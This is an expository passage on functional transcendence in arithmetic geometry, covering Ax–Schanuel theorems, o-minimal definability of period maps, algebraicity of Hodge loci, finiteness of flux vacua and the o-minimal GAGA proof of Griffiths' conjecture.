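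The Ax–Lindemann theorem follows from Ax's inequality. Let W be an algebraic subvariety of Cⁿ, and let Z be the smallest algebraic subvariety of (C^×)ⁿ containing u(W). The part of the graph above W has dimension dim W and lies in W × Z. Unless W lies in a translate of a proper rational subspace, Ax's inequality gives dim W + dim Z ≥ dim W + n, so Z is the whole space. For example, the image of the parabola z₂ = z₁² is Zariski-dense in (C^×)². Pila named the theorem Ax–Lindemann because it is the part of Ax's theorem that corresponds to Lindemann's theorem for numbers.

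### Weakly special subvarieties

On a Shimura variety S, weakly special subvarieties take the place of translated rational subspaces. Let u: Ω → S be the transcendental map from the symmetric space Ω. A positive-dimensional algebraic subvariety of the surrounding complex space cannot lie inside Ω, so an algebraic subvariety of Ω means a component of the intersection of such a variety with Ω. An algebraic subvariety of S is weakly special if the components of its preimage under u are algebraic in this sense.

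This criterion is a theorem of Ullmo and Yafaev. In the original definition, which is in terms of groups, a weakly special subvariety is the image in S of Ω₁ × {y}, where Ω₁ × Ω₂ is a splitting of the symmetric space of a special subvariety and y is a point of Ω₂. Every point is weakly special. In a product of copies of A₁, weakly special subvarieties are the components of sets defined by modular relations between two coordinates and by equations xᵢ = c for any constant c. In A₂, the products E × E′ with E fixed and E′ varying form a weakly special curve. A weakly special subvariety is special if and only if it contains a special point, so this curve is special exactly when E has complex multiplication.

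In *Ax-Lindemann for A_g*, Pila and Tsimerman (2012) proved that if V is a subvariety of A_g, then every algebraic subvariety of H_g that is maximal among those contained in the preimage of V is weakly special. In the proof of André–Oort, the special points whose number the counting theorem cannot bound therefore lie on positive-dimensional weakly special subvarieties of V, which are special because they contain special points.

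The line τ₂ = 2τ₁ in the product of two upper half-planes maps to a modular curve in A₁ × A₁. The line τ₂ = √2τ₁ is also algebraic, but its image is Zariski-dense, because two j-invariants satisfy a modular relation only when a rational matrix takes τ₁ to τ₂.

The proof compares areas. Pila and Tsimerman show that an algebraic curve of degree k in H_g has hyperbolic area at most a constant times k inside the fundamental domain. For example, when g = 1, the domain lies in the strip |x| ≤ 1/2, y ≥ √3/2, which has area ∫ dx dy/y² = 2/√3. Following an idea of Ullmo and Yafaev, they also estimate the curve's area near the boundary of H_g, where it grows without limit. The curve therefore crosses many copies of the fundamental domain. The counting theorem then gives arcs of matrices that move W within the preimage of V. Because W is maximal, these matrices map W to itself, and the resulting symmetries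 show that W is weakly special.

Pila had proved the Ax–Lindemann theorem for products of modular curves, and Ullmo and Yafaev had proved it for compact Shimura varieties. Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev proved it for all Shimura varieties in 2016, and Gao extended it to mixed Shimura varieties.

### Ax–Schanuel for Shimura varieties

Ax–Lindemann concerns algebraic relations among the coordinates of Ω and, separately, among the coordinates of S. Ax–Schanuel allows relations that mix them. Mok, Pila and Tsimerman (2017), in *Ax-Schanuel for Shimura varieties*, proved that if W is an algebraic subvariety of Ω × S and U is a component of its intersection with the graph of u, then

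dim W ≥ dim U + dim S,

unless the projection of U to S lies in a proper weakly special subvariety.

Take S = A₁ × A₁, with coordinates τ₁ and τ₂ in the half-planes and x₁ and x₂ in S. On the graph, xᵢ = j(τᵢ). Let U be the curve on which τ₂ = j(τ₁), for τ₁ in a small region where j(τ₁) has positive imaginary part. Its points are

(τ₁, j(τ₁), j(τ₁), j(j(τ₁))).

No rational matrix links τ₁ to j(τ₁), and neither coordinate is constant, so U does not project into a proper weakly special subvariety. By the theorem, any algebraic variety containing U has dimension at least 1 + 2 = 3, so the functions τ₁, j(τ₁) and j(j(τ₁)) are algebraically independent. Ax–Lindemann gives no information here because the equation τ₂ = x₁ mixes the two kinds of coordinate. The inequality fails for the curve τ₂ = 2τ₁ because this equation and the modular relation between j(τ₁) and j(2τ₁) define a surface containing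 the curve.

Pila and Tsimerman had already proved the theorem for products of copies of A₁, with derivatives included, in *Ax-Schanuel for the j-function* (2014). The function j satisfies a third-order differential equation and none of lower order, so derivatives beyond j″ add nothing to the transcendence degree. In one variable, the result is that τ, j, j′ and j″ are algebraically independent. For a general Shimura variety S with group G, Mok and colleagues show that including derivatives up to at least second order replaces dim S with dim G in the lower bound. For A₂, this raises that term from 3 to 10.

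### Proof by counting symmetries

Suppose that the theorem fails. Among all counterexamples, choose one that first minimizes dim Ω, then minimizes dim W − dim U, and finally maximizes dim U. Let Γ be the arithmetic group with S = Γ\Ω, and let F be a fundamental set in Ω on which u is definable. After passing to a finite cover of S, we may assume that only the identity in Γ has finite order.

The graph of u does not change when an element γ of Γ acts on Ω. So if U passes through the copy γF of the fundamental set F, the translate γ⁻¹W meets the graph above F in a piece of dimension dim U. Let I be the set of real matrices g in G for which gW has this property. This set is definable and contains γ⁻¹ whenever U passes through γF.

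Comparing volumes gives a lower bound for the number of copies of F that U meets. By a theorem of Jun-Muk Hwang and Wing-Keung To, the part of U within hyperbolic distance R of a fixed point has volume at least a constant times e^(βR), for some β > 0. Definability gives a uniform upper bound for the volume of the part of U above each copy of F, so U meets at least a constant times e^(βR) copies within distance R. In the upper half-plane, for example, a disc of radius R has area 2π(cosh R − 1) and the fundamental domain has area π/3, so a disc of radius 10 meets more than 66,000 copies. The matrices for copies within distance R have height at most about e^(cR), for some constant c. If T is this bound, then I contains at least a constant times T^(β/c) integer matrices of height at most T.

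This is too many for the Pila–Wilkie theorem unless I contains real algebraic curves. A refined version of the theorem supplies such a curve C with at least two integer points. Consider the translates cW as c moves along C:

- If cW changes but always contains U, the intersection of two translates still contains U and has smaller dimension than W. This contradicts the choice of dim W − dim U.
- If cW changes and does not always contain U, sweeping W along C gives a variety of dimension dim W + 1 that meets the graph in dimension dim U + 1. This contradicts the choice of dim U.
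- If cW never changes, two integer points γ₁ and γ₂ on C satisfy γ₁W = γ₂W, so γ₁⁻¹γ₂ maps W to itself.

Only the last case is possible. The powers of γ₁⁻¹γ₂ form an infinite group, whose Zariski closure is a positive-dimensional group of symmetries.

Mok and colleagues finish by showing that such symmetries allow a reduction to a smaller Ω. They consider all algebraic subvarieties that have the same Hilbert polynomial as W and meet the graph in dimension at least dim U. The Hilbert polynomial is a numerical invariant that determines dimension and degree, and a compact variety parametrises the subvarieties with a given Hilbert polynomial. The points of these large intersections therefore form a closed analytic set. This set is also definable above F, so the Peterzil–Starchenko theorem implies that its image in S × S is algebraic. This algebraicity is the new ingredient in their proof. For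 products of copies of A₁, Pila and Tsimerman had instead used the fact that SL₂(R)ⁿ has relatively few subgroups.

Since U does not project into a proper weakly special subvariety, a theorem of Deligne and André shows that loops in the algebraic image give a Zariski-dense subgroup of G. This subgroup permutes the varieties in the family containing W, so conjugation by its elements preserves Θ, the group of symmetries common to the whole family. Because the subgroup is Zariski-dense, Θ is normal in G. W can be chosen as a typical member of the family, so that its infinite symmetry group lies in Θ, which therefore has positive dimension. A normal subgroup of positive dimension splits Ω as a product Ω₁ × Ω₂, and W equals Ω₁ × W₁. The theorem for Ω₂, which has smaller dimension, then gives the inequality for W, a contradiction.

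### Variations of Hodge structure

A variation of Hodge structure attaches a Hodge structure to every point of an algebraic variety X. Its period map sends X to a quotient Γ\D, where the period domain D parametrises Hodge structures. The map from Ω to S ended in an algebraic variety, whereas the period map starts from one, and Γ\D usually has no algebraic structure. Bakker and Tsimerman (2017), in *The Ax-Schanuel conjecture for variations of Hodge structures*, therefore work in X × D. They replace the graph by the set Y of pairs (x, h) in which h represents the Hodge structure at x. The domain D lies in a projective variety Ď, which makes it possible to speak of algebraic subvarieties. If V is an algebraic subvariety of X × Ď and U is a component of V ∩ Y with

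codim U < codim V + codim Y,

then the projection of U to X lies in a proper weak Mumford–Tate subvariety. These subvarieties generalise weakly special ones: over each of them, the period map stays in the orbit of a smaller group. The theorem implies that imposing algebraic relations on periods cuts out a locus of the expected codimension, unless the symmetry group of the Hodge structures becomes smaller there.

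The proof follows the one for Shimura varieties, with two substantial changes. The usual fundamental sets are not available, so Bakker and Tsimerman construct a replacement from Wilfried Schmid's description of how Hodge structures degenerate near the boundary of X. Hwang and To's volume estimate also fails, because a general period domain contains compact subvarieties, whose volume inside a ball stops growing once the ball contains them. But period maps satisfy a differential condition called Griffiths transversality, which restricts the directions in which a Hodge structure can vary. Bakker and Tsimerman construct a function φ on D that grows like the distance from a fixed point and, near that point, is strictly convex in the allowed directions, in the sense of complex analysis. Using φ and Stokes's theorem, they show that the volume of a transverse subvariety inside the region φ < r, divided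 by e^(βr), never decreases as r grows, which gives the exponential growth that the counting argument needs.

An application in number theory motivated this work. Brian Lawrence and Akshay Venkatesh had developed a method for proving that integral points on moduli spaces are sparse. Such points represent varieties with good reduction outside a fixed finite set of primes, and their cohomology gives essentially finitely many Galois representations. Within a small p-adic disc, the points with a given representation have periods in a fixed algebraic subset of the period domain. If this subset has large enough codimension, Ax–Schanuel implies that these points are not Zariski-dense. Pila reports that Samuel Grushevsky, Gabriele Mondello, Riccardo Salvati Manni and Tsimerman also used an Ax–Schanuel theorem in geometry, to find the largest dimension of a compact subvariety of A_g.

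### Differential equations in place of counting

In *A differential approach to Ax-Schanuel, I* (2021), Blázquez-Sanz, Casale, Freitag and colleagues gave a proof that does not count points. It starts from a system of differential equations on an algebraic variety and the system's Galois group, the group of symmetries that preserve all algebraic relations between the solutions. An intersection that is too large must lie above a subvariety on which this group becomes smaller. The theorem recovers the result of Mok and colleagues and also covers the analogues of j for Fuchsian groups, which are discrete groups of symmetries of the half-plane that need not consist of whole-number matrices. According to Pila, this more natural and general method has replaced point-counting for proving such theorems.

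Bakker and Tsimerman use both methods in *Functional Transcendence of Periods and the Geometric André–Grothendieck Period Conjecture* (2022). The conjecture in the title is one of several predictions that algebraic relations between periods have geometric causes. In Maxim Kontsevich and Don Zagier's version, as Simpson explains, every identity between periods should follow from adding integrals, changing variables and applying Stokes's formula. Bakker and Tsimerman prove a version for periods that vary in families. Their result concerns the integrals themselves, whereas a period map may give only their ratios. For the curves y² = x(x − 1)(x − λ), the period map gives the ratio of the two integrals of dx/y around independent loops. Together with the two integrals of x dx/y, these integrals form a set of four functions of λ. Legendre's relation is essentially the only algebraic relation between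 the four, so they have transcendence degree 3 over the rational functions of λ.

In 2022, Pila and Tsimerman extended Ax's theorem to all commutative algebraic groups. Their 2026 paper, *Ax-Schanuel and the rank one Riemann-Hilbert correspondence*, applies this extension to the map that takes a first-order linear differential equation to the factors by which its solutions change around loops. On the plane without the origin, the equation f′ = af/z has the solution z^a, which changes by the factor e^(2πia) around a loop about the origin, so the ordinary exponential is the simplest example of such a map.

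*Counting Bessel zeros and applications*, one of two other 2026 papers that build on the differential method, derives an Ax–Schanuel theorem for Bessel functions and logarithms. With m logarithms and n Bessel equations, all in independent variables, the solutions and their derivatives have transcendence degree m + 3n over the rational functions of those variables. The 3 is the dimension of SL₂, as it was for j and its derivatives.

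In *Ax-Schanuel for the Drinfeld j-function*, Binyamini, Novikov and Saettone (2026) work in odd characteristic p, where polynomials over a finite field replace the whole numbers. Ordinary derivatives lose too much information there, because the derivative of every p-th power is zero. Binyamini and colleagues instead prove a version of the differential theorem using Hasse–Schmidt derivatives, which retain the higher coefficients of a Taylor expansion. They then use a theorem of Richard Pink to show that the exceptional subvarieties for Drinfeld's function are the weakly special ones.

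## Period maps and the algebraicity of Hodge loci

To prove the Ax–Schanuel theorem for variations of Hodge structure, Bakker and Tsimerman had to describe period maps near the points where a family of varieties degenerates. In 2018 they and Bruno Klingler proved, more generally, that every period map is definable in R_an,exp, the o-minimal structure generated by restricted analytic functions and the real exponential. Much of the behavior that had to be handled in the proof already occurs in a single family of elliptic curves.

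### Periods of the Legendre family

For each complex number t other than 0 and 1, the equation y² = x(x − 1)(x − t) defines an elliptic curve E_t. Suppose first that t lies between 0 and 1. One loop on E_t lies over a path around 0 and t, and another lies over a path around t and 1. Every other loop is a combination of these two, as far as integrals are concerned. Integrating dx/y along them gives, with suitable orientations, the periods

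A(t) = 2 ∫₀ᵗ dx/√(x(1 − x)(t − x)) = 2πF(t),

B(t) = 2i ∫ₜ¹ dx/√(x(1 − x)(x − t)) = 2πi F(1 − t),

where F(t) = 1 + t/4 + 9t²/64 + …. Their ratio τ = B/A has positive imaginary part, and E_t is the torus of the lattice Z + Zτ. At t = 1/2 the two values of F agree, so τ = i and the lattice is square.

Near t = 0 the ratio has a logarithmic singularity:

τ(t) = (i/π) log(16/t) + ψ(t),

where ψ is a convergent power series with ψ(0) = 0. If t moves once anticlockwise around 0, log t increases by 2πi and τ becomes τ + 2. The curve E_t has returned to itself, but the second loop has picked up two copies of the first, so B has become B + 2A. A circuit around 1 replaces A by A − 2B and therefore τ by τ/(1 − 2τ). These changes are the monodromy of the family. The number τ depends on the route that t has taken, but its class modulo the group Γ generated by the two substitutions does not. Sending t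 to this class gives the period map of the family, from the plane without 0 and 1 to Γ\H.

### Period domains

A Hodge structure of weight k consists of a lattice H_Z and a splitting of its complexification into subspaces H^{p,q} with p + q = k, where complex conjugation exchanges H^{p,q} and H^{q,p}. The degree-k cohomology of a smooth projective variety has such a splitting. For E_t, the weight is 1, the lattice has rank 2, and H^{1,0} is the line spanned by the period vector (A, B). The ratio τ determines this line.

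A polarisation is an integer-valued pairing Q on the lattice that is compatible with the splitting and makes the Hodge norm ‖v‖² = Q(v, Cv) positive for every nonzero real vector v. Here C is the Weil operator, which multiplies H^{p,q} by i^{p−q}. The period domain D parametrises the Hodge structures on a fixed lattice that are polarised by Q and have given dimensions of the H^{p,q}. The real group G that preserves Q acts transitively on D, so D = G/M, where M is the compact subgroup fixing a point.

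For elliptic curves D is the upper half-plane, and for abelian varieties of dimension g it is the Siegel half-space H_g. In both cases the quotient by an arithmetic group is an algebraic variety, which is exceptional. When H^{3,0}, H^{2,1}, H^{1,2} and H^{0,3} all have dimension one, as happens for certain Calabi–Yau threefolds, D contains a compact curve. If the plane W = H^{3,0} ⊕ H^{1,2} is fixed, any line in W can serve as the new H^{3,0}, with its orthogonal complement in W as the new H^{1,2}. Conjugation determines the other two lines. The lines in W form a projective line, which gives the compact curve in D. The upper half-plane contains no compact curve, because the coordinate τ would have to be constant on such a curve.

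Phillip Griffiths, Colleen Robles and Domingo Toledo used such curves to prove that Γ\D has no algebraic structure for a large class of domains D. When G is simple and D does not fibre holomorphically or antiholomorphically over a Hermitian symmetric space, chains of compact rational curves connect any two points of D. If Γ\D were algebraic, these chains would force its fundamental group to be finite, but Γ is infinite.

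### Siegel sets

To say that a map into Γ\D is definable, one needs finitely many coordinate charts on Γ\D with definable changes of coordinates. Siegel sets provide them. In the upper half-plane a Siegel set is a region

|x| ≤ R, y ≥ η,

where τ = x + iy. For suitable R and η it contains the standard fundamental domain of SL₂(Z), and only finitely many elements of SL₂(Z) move it to a region that overlaps it. The reason is that a substitution with lower row (c, d) and c ≠ 0 sends τ to a point of imaginary part at most 1/(c²y). If both imaginary parts are at least η, then |c| ≤ 1/η and y is bounded, which leaves finitely many possibilities for d. The bound on x then leaves finitely many substitutions.

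In a general group G, unipotent matrices replace the translation x and a commuting group of scalings replaces y. A Siegel set consists of products of a unipotent matrix from a bounded set, a scaling whose basic ratios are bounded below, and a remaining factor from a bounded set. Finitely many Siegel sets cover Γ\D, and only finitely many elements of Γ produce overlaps between them. Gluing them gives Γ\D a semialgebraic atlas, even when Γ\D has no complex algebraic structure.

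On the modular curve SL₂(Z)\H, this atlas uses the coordinates x and 1/y near infinity, while the atlas given by the algebraic coordinate j uses q = e^(2πix)e^(−2πy). Converting between them requires the exponential function, so the two atlases agree in R_an,exp but not in the smaller structure of semialgebraic sets.

A definable map into D may not stay definable when composed with the quotient map. For example, the half-line x = y with y ≥ 1 is semialgebraic in the upper half-plane, but its image in SL₂(Z)\H winds around the missing point at infinity infinitely many times. The image is not definable because it meets the real axis of the j-line at infinitely many isolated points. No finite collection of Siegel sets of the above form covers the half-line.

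### The definability theorem

In *Tame topology of arithmetic quotients and algebraicity of Hodge loci* (2018), Bakker, Klingler and Tsimerman proved that if a smooth quasi-projective complex variety S carries a polarised variation of Hodge structure, its period map S → Γ\D is definable in R_an,exp. Their proof shows that this kind of winding never happens.

They first compactify S by adding hypersurfaces that cross like coordinate hyperplanes. Finitely many polydiscs cover the result, so they only need to treat one polydisc, with coordinates t₁, …, tₙ and the hyperplanes tⱼ = 0 removed. If tⱼ = e^(2πizⱼ), the strips 0 ≤ Re zⱼ ≤ 1, with Im zⱼ bounded below, map onto the punctured polydisc near its missing points.

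By a theorem of Borel, the eigenvalues of each monodromy matrix Tⱼ are roots of unity. In the Legendre family the circuit around 0 has only the eigenvalue 1. A circuit around both 0 and 1, which is a circuit around infinity, has a matrix with trace −2 and hence only the eigenvalue −1. Replacing the local coordinate at infinity by its square root squares this matrix and makes both eigenvalues 1. After such a change in general, Tⱼ has a nilpotent logarithm Nⱼ. Wilfried Schmid's nilpotent orbit theorem gives the lifted period map the form

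Φ̃(z) = exp(z₁N₁ + … + zₙNₙ) · Ψ(t₁, …, tₙ),

where Ψ remains analytic when some of the tⱼ are zero. Near t = 0 in the Legendre family this is the formula

τ = 2z + (i log 16)/π + ψ(e^(2πiz)).

The lifted map is definable because the exponential of the nilpotent matrices is a polynomial in the zⱼ, Ψ is a restricted analytic function on a slightly smaller polydisc, and e^(2πiz) is definable on a vertical strip.

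It remains to show that the lifted map sends the strips into finitely many Siegel sets. For the Legendre family this follows from the formula, since Re τ is bounded and Im τ is bounded below. Schmid had proved that a single Siegel set suffices for any variation in one variable. Green, Griffiths, Laza and Robles showed that one is not always enough in several variables, so Bakker and colleagues prove the statement for finitely many.

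They recognise Siegel sets by means of the Hodge form h, the inner product whose norm is the Hodge norm. If a basis e₁, …, e_m of the lattice's rational vector space and a constant C satisfy the following conditions throughout a region, the region lies in finitely many Siegel sets:

1. |h(eᵢ, eⱼ)| ≤ C h(eᵢ, eᵢ) for all i and j.
2. h(eᵢ, eᵢ) ≤ C h(eⱼ, eⱼ) for i < j.
3. The product of all the h(eᵢ, eᵢ) is at most C det h.

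For an elliptic curve, a suitable basis has squared norms 1/y and |τ|²/y and inner product x/y, and the determinant is 1. The conditions become |x| ≤ C, |τ|² ≥ 1/C and |τ|² ≤ Cy². Together they bound |x| from above and y from below, as a Siegel set requires.

In several variables, write yⱼ = Im zⱼ and consider the region where y₁ ≥ … ≥ yₙ > 1. Other orders of the variables work in the same way. Eduardo Cattani, Aroldo Kaplan and Schmid, and also Masaki Kashiwara, had shown that the squared norms of suitable basis vectors grow like

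(y₁/y₂)^(s₁) ⋯ (yₙ₋₁/yₙ)^(sₙ₋₁) yₙ^(sₙ).

The integers s₁, …, sₙ depend on the vector and come from N₁, N₁ + N₂, and so on. For an elliptic curve, the exponents are −1 and 1. In general, the exponents in each position sum to zero over the basis, so the product of the squared norms is bounded. Since det h is constant, this gives the third condition. Dividing the region into finitely many parts according to the order of the norms gives the second condition.

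The first condition concerns inner products, for which the growth formula is not enough. Bakker and colleagues show that each inner product is a polynomial in the Re zⱼ, the yⱼ and their inverses, with restricted analytic coefficients, divided by a function that grows like a monomial. They prove that such an expression is bounded on the whole region if it is bounded on curves where some of the zⱼ are fixed and the others are linear functions of one variable. To isolate the individual terms of the polynomial, they substitute z₁ = mz₂ + c for several values of m and c and take linear combinations. Schmid's one-variable theorem gives the bound on the curves. This completes the proof, because the quotient map from D to Γ\D is definable on each of the finitely many Siegel sets.

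When Γ\D is itself algebraic, definability recovers a theorem of Borel that the period map is algebraic. Its graph is analytic and definable, so the Peterzil–Starchenko theorem applies. For the Legendre family followed by the map to A₁, the algebraic formula is

j = 256(t² − t + 1)³ / (t²(t − 1)²),

which equals 1728 at t = 1/2. Borel also proved that the map extends to the Baily–Borel compactification, which does not follow directly from definability.

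### Where extra Hodge classes appear

A Hodge class in a Hodge structure of weight 2k is an integral class in H^{k,k}. The Hodge locus of a family is the set of parameters at which the Hodge structure, or one built from it by tensor products and duals, has more Hodge classes than at a typical parameter.

Consider the products E_s × E_t of two Legendre curves. Each factor contributes one Hodge class to the second cohomology of the product, and another appears exactly when E_s and E_t are isogenous. In terms of periods, this means that τ(s) = (aτ(t) + b)/(cτ(t) + d) for some whole numbers a, b, c, d with ad − bc > 0. Such an equation looks transcendental in s and t. But for s and t between 0 and 1, the equation τ(s) = 2τ(t) implies

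t²(1 + s)² = 4s(2 − t)²,

which is a form of John Landen's eighteenth-century transformation of elliptic integrals. The whole Hodge locus is an infinite union of algebraic curves like this one.

Quartic surfaces in projective space form a space of dimension 34, and a typical one contains no line. Those that do form a subvariety of dimension 33, because the lines form a four-dimensional family and containing a given line imposes five conditions. On this subvariety the class of the line is an extra Hodge class, and polynomial equations in the coefficients of the quartic express the existence of the line. The Hodge conjecture predicts similar behaviour in every algebraic family, because it states that each Hodge class on a smooth projective variety is a combination, with rational coefficients, of classes of algebraic subvarieties.

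Countably many algebraic families parametrise the subvarieties of the members of a family, and hence the combinations of their classes. Let Y be a component of the Hodge locus. If the Hodge conjecture holds, then Y is covered by countably many algebraic subsets of S over which the extra classes come from subvarieties. By Baire's theorem, one of these subsets contains an open part of Y, and it follows that Y is algebraic. The conjecture is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* reported that the company was close to a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, dated 4 December 2026, discusses announced solutions only for the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

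Cattani, Pierre Deligne and Kaplan proved in 1995, without assuming the Hodge conjecture, that the Hodge locus is a countable union of algebraic subvarieties. Their theorem covers all polarised variations of Hodge structure, including those that do not come from families of varieties. The condition that a given class is a Hodge class is analytic in the parameter, so the difficulty lies at the missing points of S, where the closure of an analytic set may not be analytic, as happens with the graph of e^(1/t) at t = 0. Cattani, Deligne and Kaplan wrote down equations for the locus near these points using the several-variable SL₂-orbit theorem, which gives a precise expansion of the period map there. They deduced from the equations that the closure of the locus is analytic in a compactification of S, and therefore algebraic by Chow's theorem.

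Bakker and colleagues avoid these equations in their proof. In Γ\D, the Hodge structures with a given kind of extra Hodge class form the image of a smaller quotient Γ′\D′. This image is definable, and so is its preimage in S under the period map. The preimage is also a closed analytic set, so it is algebraic by the Peterzil–Starchenko theorem. The proof still relies on Schmid's theory and the growth of Hodge norms, but not on the full SL₂-orbit theorem, because Kashiwara had derived the growth estimates without it.

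The step from Γ′\D′ to Γ\D needed a correction after publication. It depends on a result in Martin Orr's *Height bounds and the Siegel property* (2016) that finitely many translates of a Siegel set for a group contain any given Siegel set for a subgroup. Christian Schnell and Emmanuel Ullmo independently noticed that the atlas on a quotient Γ\G/M also depends on the choice of a maximal compact subgroup K containing M. Bakker, Klingler and Tsimerman show in their *Erratum* that different choices of K give incompatible atlases on SL₂(Z)\SL₂(R). They also prove that a map between quotients is definable if it respects the choices of K, but may not be definable otherwise. Orr and Schnell corrected the result on Siegel sets accordingly. For Hodge structures, the subgroup that preserves the Hodge norm is a natural choice of K, and maps between Hodge structures respect this choice. The theorems on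 period maps and Hodge loci therefore still hold, with one citation in the proof replaced.

### Self-dual classes and string theory

In even weight the Weil operator satisfies C² = 1, and every Hodge class v satisfies Cv = v. Classes with this property are called self-dual, and in weight 4 they may also have components in H^{4,0} and H^{0,4}. Split a real class into v = v₊ + v₋, where Cv₊ = v₊ and Cv₋ = −v₋. Then

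‖v‖² = ‖v₊‖² + ‖v₋‖² ≥ ‖v₊‖² − ‖v₋‖² = Q(v, v),

with equality exactly when v is self-dual. In a single Hodge structure, the self-dual integral classes with Q(v, v) = q therefore lie on a sphere of radius √q, and there are only finitely many.

Bakker, Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Finiteness for self-dual classes in integral variations of Hodge structure*, extended this finiteness to families. For a polarised variation of even weight on a smooth algebraic variety X and an integer q ≥ 1, they proved that the pairs (x, v), where v is a self-dual integral class at x with Q(v, v) = q, form a definable set. This set is closed and real-analytic, and maps properly to X with finite fibres. It therefore has finitely many connected components, and the number of such classes at x is bounded uniformly over X. A companion result covers anti-self-dual classes, those with Cv = −v.

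Binary quadratic forms show the difference between Hodge classes and these more general ones. The form aX² + bXY + cY², with whole-number coefficients, represents a class in the symmetric square of the cohomology of the elliptic curve with parameter τ, a Hodge structure of weight 2. It is a Hodge class when

aτ² + bτ + c = 0,

so that the curve has complex multiplication. It is anti-self-dual when

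a|τ|² + b Re τ + c = 0,

which describes a semicircle or a vertical half-line in the upper half-plane. Fixing Q(v, v) amounts to fixing the discriminant b² − 4ac, and Gauss's reduction theory shows that SL₂(Z) has finitely many orbits of forms with a given nonzero discriminant. The quotient therefore contains finitely many CM points or finitely many such curves for each discriminant.

A curve of real dimension one cannot be a complex algebraic subset. In general, the loci of self-dual classes are not even complex analytic, because C does not vary holomorphically with x, so the Peterzil–Starchenko theorem does not apply to them. Definability is still enough to prove finiteness. The curves in the example are semialgebraic, because on each one −τ̄ is a rational Möbius transform of τ, so j and its complex conjugate satisfy a modular equation. Bakker and colleagues leave open whether the loci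 are always semialgebraic.

The question came from physics. In F-theory, a version of string theory, *flux vacua* arise from Calabi–Yau fourfolds. *Finiteness Theorems and Counting Conjectures for the Flux Landscape* (2023) describes them in terms of variations of Hodge structure. A flux is, up to a possible half-integral shift, an integral class v in the degree-four cohomology of the fourfold. It contributes an energy proportional to ‖v‖² − Q(v, v), which varies with the shape of the fourfold and vanishes exactly when v is self-dual. A vacuum is a shape for which v is self-dual. The vacua where v is a Hodge class are the supersymmetric ones with zero energy density.

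A consistency condition, the tadpole bound, requires Q(v, v) to be at most one twelfth of the fourfold's Euler characteristic. Only finitely many values of q can therefore occur, so the theorem implies that the vacua of a given algebraic family of fourfolds form finitely many connected components. The theorem does not estimate their number, which may be enormous. Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated that a single fourfold with a tadpole bound of 151,704 has about 10^272,000 flux vacua. The theorem also does not imply finiteness for string theory as a whole, because nobody has proved that Calabi–Yau fourfolds form finitely many families.

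## Griffiths' conjecture on the images of period maps

Smooth quintic hypersurfaces in four-dimensional projective space are Calabi–Yau threefolds that depend on 101 parameters. The period map sends each one to the point representing its Hodge structure in a quotient Γ\D of dimension 5354. The image is 101-dimensional, but Γ\D has no algebraic structure, so polynomial equations make no sense on it. In a 1970 survey of open problems, Phillip Griffiths nevertheless conjectured that the images of period maps are quasi-projective varieties. A quasi-projective variety is a closed subvariety of projective space with a smaller closed subvariety removed.

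Griffiths assumed that the period map is proper, meaning that the preimage of every compact set is compact. Without this assumption, the image can have gaps. For example, removing t = 1/2 from the base of the Legendre family removes a point from the image. Griffiths had shown how to fill such gaps when the base is smooth, by extending the period map over the boundary points around which the monodromy is finite. For a general period map, the conjecture therefore concerns the closure of the image.

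### The Griffiths line bundle

Pila says the conjecture appears in the survey under the heading "Existence of automorphic forms". These forms are sections of a line bundle on Γ\D. For a Hodge structure of weight k, let F^p be the sum of the subspaces H^{r,k−r} with r ≥ p. The Griffiths line bundle L attaches to each point of Γ\D the tensor product of the determinants (top exterior powers) of all the F^p.

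For an elliptic curve, F⁰ is the whole cohomology group and contributes nothing to L, while F¹ is the line spanned by dx/y. A section of L^m is a modular form of weight m, a function of the lattice that changes by the factor λ^(−m) when the lattice is rescaled by λ. The forms g₂³ and g₂³ − 27g₃² both have weight 12, and j is 1728 times their ratio. These two sections of L¹² therefore identify A₁ with the projective line minus a point. A line bundle is ample if sections of some power embed the space in a projective space in this way. Griffiths expected L to be ample on the image of every proper period map.

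His reason was that the Hodge norm gives L a metric whose curvature is never negative in the directions that Griffiths transversality allows, and is positive wherever the period map is an immersion. On the upper half-plane the curvature is dx dy/(4πy²). The fundamental domain has hyperbolic area π/3, so the total curvature is 1/12 and L¹² has degree 1. This agrees with the fact that g₂³ − 27g₃² vanishes to first order at the missing point at infinity and nowhere else.

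Theorems of Kodaira and Grauert show that a compact analytic space with a positive line bundle is projective, and Griffiths proved his conjecture when the image is compact. Andrew Sommese proved it when the image has only isolated singularities. He later showed that every period image has a quasi-projective desingularisation, but this does not imply that the image itself is algebraic. When Γ\D is a Shimura variety, the conjecture follows because Baily and Borel proved that Γ\D is quasi-projective and Borel proved that the period map is algebraic.

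### Serre's theorem and the exponential function

Jean-Pierre Serre's 1956 paper *Géométrie algébrique et géométrie analytique*, known as GAGA, extended Chow's theorem from analytic subsets of projective space to coherent sheaves. A coherent sheaf generalises a vector bundle by allowing the dimension of its fibres to change from point to point. Locally, it has finitely many generators and finitely many relations between them, with functions on the space as coefficients. For example, the functions that vanish on a given subvariety form a coherent sheaf called its ideal sheaf.

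Serre proved that on a projective variety every analytic coherent sheaf comes from an algebraic one, which is unique up to isomorphism, and that every analytic map between algebraic coherent sheaves is algebraic. Chow's theorem follows by applying this result to ideal sheaves.

Both statements about sheaves can fail on a variety that is not compact. On the complex line, multiplication by e^z maps the sheaf of functions to itself, but no polynomial gives this map. The ideal sheaf generated by e^z − 1 has infinitely many zeros, at the points 2πik for integers k, but a nonzero algebraic ideal sheaf on the line has only finitely many. These examples do not extend to the projective line because e^z has an essential singularity at infinity.

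Non-isomorphic algebraic sheaves can also become isomorphic as analytic sheaves. For example, an elliptic curve without its point at infinity has one algebraic line bundle, up to isomorphism, for each point of the full curve, but all of these bundles are analytically trivial.

### Definable analytic spaces

Bakker and Tsimerman had known each other since graduate school, where they seemed to be on "pretty different paths math-wise", Bakker told Quanta Magazine. Bakker worked on geometry and Tsimerman on number theory. Tsimerman later looked for fields, such as Hodge theory, where his tools were useful but unfamiliar. With Brunebarbe, they announced a proof of Griffiths' conjecture in November 2018 (Bakker, Brunebarbe and Tsimerman, 2018, *o-minimal GAGA and a conjecture of Griffiths*). The paper appeared in *Inventiones mathematicae* with a partly reorganised argument (Bakker, Brunebarbe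 and Tsimerman, 2022, *o-minimal GAGA and a conjecture of Griffiths*). The paper replaces Serre's assumption of compactness with definability, as Peterzil and Starchenko had done for Chow's theorem. Sarnak calls Tsimerman both a problem solver and a theory builder.

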